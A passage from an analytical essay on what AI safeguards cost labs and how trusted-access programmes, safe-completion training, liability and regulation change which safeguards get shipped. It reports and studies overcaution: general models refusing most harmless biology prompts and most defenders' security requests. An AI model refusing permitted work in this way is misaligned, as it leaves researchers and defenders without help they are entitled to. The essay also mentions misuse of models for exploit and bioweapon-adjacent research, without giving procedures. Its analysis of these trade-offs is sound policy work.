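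Anthropic also adopted a shorter waiting period by itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait Amodei proposed for every lab is about four to six times as long. Because he gave both figures in the same essay, the difference between them is the closest thing available to a published measure of how much rivals affect what a lab will accept.

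The comparison is rough. Amodei called the 14 days a small first step and an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the wait could grow. A company might also propose a high figure to legislators because it expects them to reduce it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considered the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Whether he is right depends on how quickly AI could start improving itself, but a wait that is only a small burden on Anthropic will probably also do little to slow it down.

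Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares were still up about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading can't show what a delay costs, and investors may have been reacting to something else, but the rise doesn't support the idea that shareholders punish every sign of caution.

### The charge of regulatory capture

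David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. VandeHei and Allen reported that he argues audits and similar requirements are fixed costs, which big labs can absorb but startups can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take half the revenue of a startup that earned $100 million, but less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, which is in the tens of billions.

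Legislators could reduce this problem by exempting small developers, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing them unnecessary work. But people can download and modify many smaller models, which may then have few safeguards left, and an exemption broad enough to protect startups could also apply to some of these models.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom and that regulation can change those incentives. But Karpf objected to letting Amodei set the pace, because Anthropic was ahead and a leader has an interest in a rule that stops everyone where they are.

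A lab that wanted to protect its lead and a lab that sincerely wanted to be safer might ask for the same law, so we can't tell from the request alone which motive is stronger. The law's details offer some clues. Audit requirements for everyone would mainly burden small competitors, while a waiting period for only the most advanced models would mainly burden the leaders and give others time to catch up. Amodei's proposals contain both kinds of requirement, so a wish to protect a lead explains some of them better than others.

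Sacks had made a different argument in September. He wrote that the leading labs were the frontier, so the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them to agree not to. Constantin's (2026) *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* reported that he opposed suspending antitrust law to allow this, saying it would let them "form a cartel", and that he rejected an approval process for new models. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported that he thought fears about AI were becoming a panic.

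Sacks's position makes sense if the danger is small, because little is lost when a lab declines to slow down alone. But the position is incomplete if the danger is large. A lab that slows down without an enforceable agreement bears the whole competitive disadvantage, which is why labs say they can't do it. By early December the White House had obtained a voluntary accord in which the labs promised to police themselves, but Congress had passed no new law.

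### When a safeguard can pay for itself

Amodei argues that competition can also encourage safeguards, by creating a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, other companies become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. They may have had other reasons, such as expecting regulation, and a framework costs much less to adopt than a strict classifier.

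Business customers should be most willing to pay for safeguards that protect them. A bank that uses an AI model to answer customers would suffer directly if an attacker tricked the model into revealing account details, so it may choose a model that resists such attacks. The same bank gains little from a classifier that blocks questions about biological viruses, and may resent having those questions blocked if it lends to biotechnology firms. Customer demand is therefore more likely to produce strong data protection than strong protection against biological weapons.

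Legal liability can cover some of the harm that customers ignore. Sacks argues that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. Stricter European Union rules will treat software as a product from 9 December 2026. They impose strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove the maker was careless.

Liability can change a lab's decision without any agreement between labs. In the two-lab example, suppose the courts made a lab pay for a quarter of the $20 billion of damage to outsiders. Its loss from an incident would double from $5 billion to $10 billion, and the safeguard would be worth $200 million a year to it. That is more than the $150 million cost of adopting the safeguard alone, so the lab would ship the safeguard whatever its rival did.

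Legal liability works less well for the largest disasters. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, and victims may be unable to prove which model an attacker used. Managers also have to believe that the courts will make them pay, and a lawsuit that may come in five years is easier to discount than a customer threatening to leave today.

Governments can make a missing safeguard expensive much sooner. The export-control order in June kept Anthropic's best model off the market until the company had a classifier that satisfied officials. Nolan reported that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, after officials found similar capabilities in that model. When the same authority restricts both companies, neither gains as many customers from the other's caution. But American officials have much less influence over Chinese labs, and a customer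 tired of restrictions can download a Chinese model.

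## What lowers the cost, or corrects a mistaken view of it?

Competition limits how much a lab will give up for a safeguard, so a cheaper safeguard is more likely to ship. But cutting the cost helps only if managers know about it. In the earlier invented example, managers skipped a safeguard that would have cost $50 million a year because they believed it would cost $200 million. If engineers had cut the true cost to $30 million, the managers would still have skipped it unless their estimate had also fallen below $100 million. If the safeguard really had cost $200 million, a better estimate would not have changed the managers' decision, and engineers would have had to make the safeguard cheaper.

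Gentler training methods and fallback lower the real cost of safeguards. Labs can also lift restrictions for people they trust, give partial answers instead of refusing, or reserve their most expensive safeguards for the riskiest tasks. In factories, managing safety and operations together may also lower the real cost of safeguards.

### Trusted access for security work

Trusted access works best when a small group of users gets most of the false positives. In an earlier example, classifiers interrupted 41% of sessions for a tenth of users and 1% for everyone else, an average of 5%. Suppose half of the affected users get trusted access and their interruption rate falls to 1%. The average drops to 3%, so the lab has removed two-fifths of all interruptions by vetting one user in twenty. Safeguards for everyone else stay as strict as before.

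Security staff are an obvious group to vet. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates.

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer several levels of access.

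| Company | Open to individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Daybreak) | Blue: fewer refusals from some general models, for defensive work such as analysing malware | Red: specialised security models, and fewer refusals from more of the general models |
| Anthropic (Cyber Verification Program) | Defense Access: incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Red Team Access: authorised break-in tests and exploit development, up to 75 users. Specialized Access: testing critical infrastructure, up to 25 users |

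OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 and restricts it more than the rest of Daybreak. OpenAI says organisations with Red access need separate approval to use it. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a small number of customers had it at first and that OpenAI planned to extend it to all Red customers within weeks. Researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They had also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs many servers. Defenders would want to find such flaws before attackers, who would want the exploits.

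The clearest test of what each level of access changes involves GPT-5.6-Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models would respond to advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
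| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the separate system that screens security requests, but this made almost no difference here because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused nearly every request. OpenAI had to train a different model to avoid those refusals. An earlier specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, still refused more than four in ten of the test requests, even though only approved users had access to it.

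OpenAI designed the Blue tier for ordinary defensive work but tested it on advanced attacks, so the results don't show that Blue is useless. The test also measures only whether a model responds, not how good its answer is. On a separate test of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed reports.

Trusted access also replaces some of the burden of refusals with the burden of vetting. Individuals who want Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives target decision times of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though heavy demand was slowing the latter. Most members must let Anthropic retain their data, and some approved work may still trigger a block.

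### Trusted access for biology

Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. Professional biologists can use these models when Fable 5's restrictions block their work.

There is no known public test of how much the programme reduces refusals. Anthropic could run one with the protein-design prompts that Weidener and colleagues wrote. Claude Opus 4.7 refused most of the harmless ones, and repeating the test with an approved account would show how many of those refusals the programme prevents.

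OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions with OpenAI service agreements. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things, before approving it. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Vetting can establish a person's identity and employer more easily than their intentions. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. People like these might have had the credentials to pass a simple identity check. A qualified scientist may also work for a government with a weapons programme, and several states probably have one, according to a US intelligence assessment cited in Anthropic's August post. A lab therefore needs to keep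 monitoring approved users, which adds to the cost of trusted access.

### Partial help instead of refusal

Trusted access doesn't help people who never apply. OpenAI tried to help them in 2025 by changing how a model responds to risky questions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the problem. OpenAI's o3 model answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly. The model had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, which a malicious user can hide.

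With safe completions, the model learns to judge its own answer instead. During reinforcement learning, one score measures how helpful the answer is, h, and another measures how well it follows the safety rules, s. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

The table shows how this could work for a borderline question, with invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
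|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Training would favour the general explanation. If even a general answer would be dangerous, its safety score falls too, and the best choice is a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in whether they learned refusals or safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer than the refusal version on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal version's. The reviewers found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful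 53% of the time and the refusal version's more helpful 30% of the time.

This is good evidence that a lab can make a model more helpful without making it less safe overall, because the researchers changed only one thing. Honest users benefited only modestly, however. On the researchers' four-point scale, helpfulness rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on harmless and dual-use ones. A flat refusal scores lowest by definition, so adding an explanation and alternatives raises the score even when the user had no legitimate need.

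The new version was also slightly less safe on malicious prompts about crime and other wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues thought the extra failures were probably less severe. Someone might also piece together a dangerous procedure from many general answers, which a test of single prompts wouldn't detect.

The method also didn't end over-refusal at OpenAI. GPT-5.5, a later model, refused more than half of the harmless prompts in Weidener and colleagues' test. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach that keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. That should make refusals less annoying, but a biologist who needs the answer still won't get it.

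### Reserving expensive safeguards for the riskiest tasks

A lab may reject a safeguard because it would be too expensive to apply to everything. It could apply the safeguard only to the small share of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. If all tasks cost the same to run, the increase in total cost is:

increase = share of tasks × (cost multiple − 1)

A safeguard that triples the cost of 1% of tasks raises the total cost by 1% × 2, or 2%. Even one that made those tasks 100 times as expensive would only about double the total. A lab could therefore afford to have several models, or a person, review each of these tasks.

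The dangerous tasks may also be the longest ones. If each uses ten times as much computing as an ordinary task, that 1% of tasks accounts for about 9% of all computing, and tripling the computing they use raises the total by about 18%.

The main objection is that the lab first has to recognise the dangerous tasks. Suppose 1% of tasks are dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 5.85% of all tasks, so tripling the cost of flagged tasks raises the total by 11.7%, compared with 2% for a perfect classifier. If the safeguard made flagged tasks 100 times as expensive, the total would be nearly seven times as high. One dangerous task in ten would still get no extra protection, and those could be the worst ones, because skilled attackers disguise their requests as ordinary research.

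Labs already use cheap checks to decide where to apply expensive ones. For example, Cunningham and colleagues' probe greatly reduced the computing that Anthropic's classifiers needed. This is strong evidence that applying a safeguard selectively can save money, though it comes from a fairly cheap safeguard rather than one that makes a task 100 times as expensive.

A lab can also control where a model can act, so that it has to judge less often whether a request is suspicious. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode in its coding product that reviews any action needing extra permissions before the model carries it out. Every such action is reviewed, whether or not the request looks suspicious. This can stop a model from deleting a company's files, but it can't stop a user from reading dangerous instructions on the screen.

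The share of tasks that a lab considers dangerous can also grow. In 2025, an Anthropic representative quoted in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* said the company wanted to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse. A year later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. If safeguards tripled the cost of 20% of tasks instead of 1%, total cost would rise by 40% instead of 2%.

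### Giving decision-makers a better estimate

Managers may still reject a safeguard that has become less burdensome if they rely on old figures or the last complaint they heard. The table shows how staff could report a hypothetical classifier's effects more usefully to a release committee.

| What the committee might hear | What would help it more |
|---|---|
| Coding scores fell by two points | The score was 63% without the classifier and 61% with it, and the true loss is probably between zero and four points |
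| Users sent 3,000 complaints | The classifier blocked 0.2% of all harmless requests, but 9% of those from biologists |
| Nothing about attacks | The classifier and the model together stopped 90 of 100 test attacks, and the model alone stopped 55 |
| Launch will slip by a month | A weaker classifier could be ready in a week and would stop 80 of the 100 attacks |

Publishing results with and without a safeguard lets people outside the team check its cost. OpenAI has done this for safe completions and for security refusals, and Anthropic has published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights. But no lab seems to have tested whether such results make managers' beliefs about the cost more accurate. The closest evidence is Zohar and Polachek's factory experiment, in which the feedback was about what supervisors emphasised rather than what safety cost.

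Reporting uncertainty can show whether a disagreement about cost would change the decision. In the example at the start of this section, the company should ship the safeguard if it costs less than $100 million a year. If staff report a likely range of $40 million to $90 million, managers can stop arguing about the exact figure. If the range is $40 million to $200 million, they have a reason to pay for better tests. Yuan and colleagues published error bars, as Anthropic did for its Fable 5.1 comparison, but there is no direct evidence from labs or the factory studies that reporting uncertainty improves decisions.

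Counting the harm that safeguards prevent, as well as the complaints about them, would help correct the imbalance that Repenning and Sterman described in factories. Their work is better evidence for the imbalance than for this remedy. Anthropic's report on the five biology cases, for example, documents possible harm that its staff detected. A committee would probably remember five specific cases better than a small change in an estimated risk.

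Counts of blocked requests are easy to misread. They rise when a lab makes its classifier stricter, even if all the extra blocks are mistakes, and when more people try to misuse the model. Test attacks are a fairer measure because the lab can run the same ones with and without the safeguard, but they don't show how many real attackers would have succeeded.

A lab can also set its thresholds before it is under pressure to launch, and some evidence from labs suggests that this affects decisions. Anthropic's earlier policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached a specified level of dangerous capability, or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was far enough below that level. OpenAI had defined its Critical level before it built GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company slowed the model's release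 to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking skills could reach that level.

OpenAI might have waited even without a written threshold, because the Hugging Face incident had already drawn attention to the danger. A lab can also rewrite its rules when they become inconvenient, but that requires a visible change, which is harder than deciding on launch day that a bad result doesn't matter.

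These thresholds concern danger, but labs could set similar ones for cost. For example, a lab could decide before testing a classifier what false-positive rate would lead it to weaken or delay the classifier. Sharma and colleagues capped false positives before choosing their classifiers' settings. If managers agree on a limit in advance, they can't later judge the result by how much they want to launch.

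### Who loses

Trusted access favours large institutions, which already have compliance staff and security certificates. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that restricting the model protects companies that can afford compliance but leaves independent maintainers of open-source software exposed. Those companies also depend on that software, so a flaw that a volunteer maintainer couldn't find may end up in a bank's systems.

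The labs have responded by letting individuals apply for the lower tiers, and Anthropic's lower tier includes Mythos models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that work on open-source security. Small organisations can also hire one of the security firms that OpenAI says use its most advanced models for their customers.

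These measures help individuals and small firms less. OpenAI's Blue tier doesn't reduce refusals on the company's newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so individual defenders have to use older models or accept the standard safeguards. To qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access, a small testing firm with neither a recognised accreditation nor a recent credit for finding a flaw must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. A talented newcomer may meet neither condition. OpenAI's biology programme doesn't admit researchers without an institution.

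Relaxing these requirements would help more honest users but would also make it easier for an attacker to get in. A lab could reduce the unfairness with less risk by paying for small applicants' security keys and reviews, since the requirements would stay the same.

When a lab picks a safeguard because it is cheap, people outside the lab can also lose. Suppose a lab is choosing between two safeguards against an incident that would cost it $5 billion and outsiders another $20 billion.

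| | Cheap safeguard | Stronger safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $10 million | $60 million |
| Yearly chance of an incident | Falls from 3% to 2.5% | Falls from 3% to 1% |
| Company's yearly gain after costs | $15 million | $40 million |
| Yearly harm to outsiders avoided | $100 million | $400 million |

Managers who look only at the first row will choose the cheaper safeguard. Compared with the stronger safeguard, that choice loses the company $25 million a year and outsiders $300 million. Even a perfectly accurate cost estimate wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the managers also need to know how much protection each safeguard provides.
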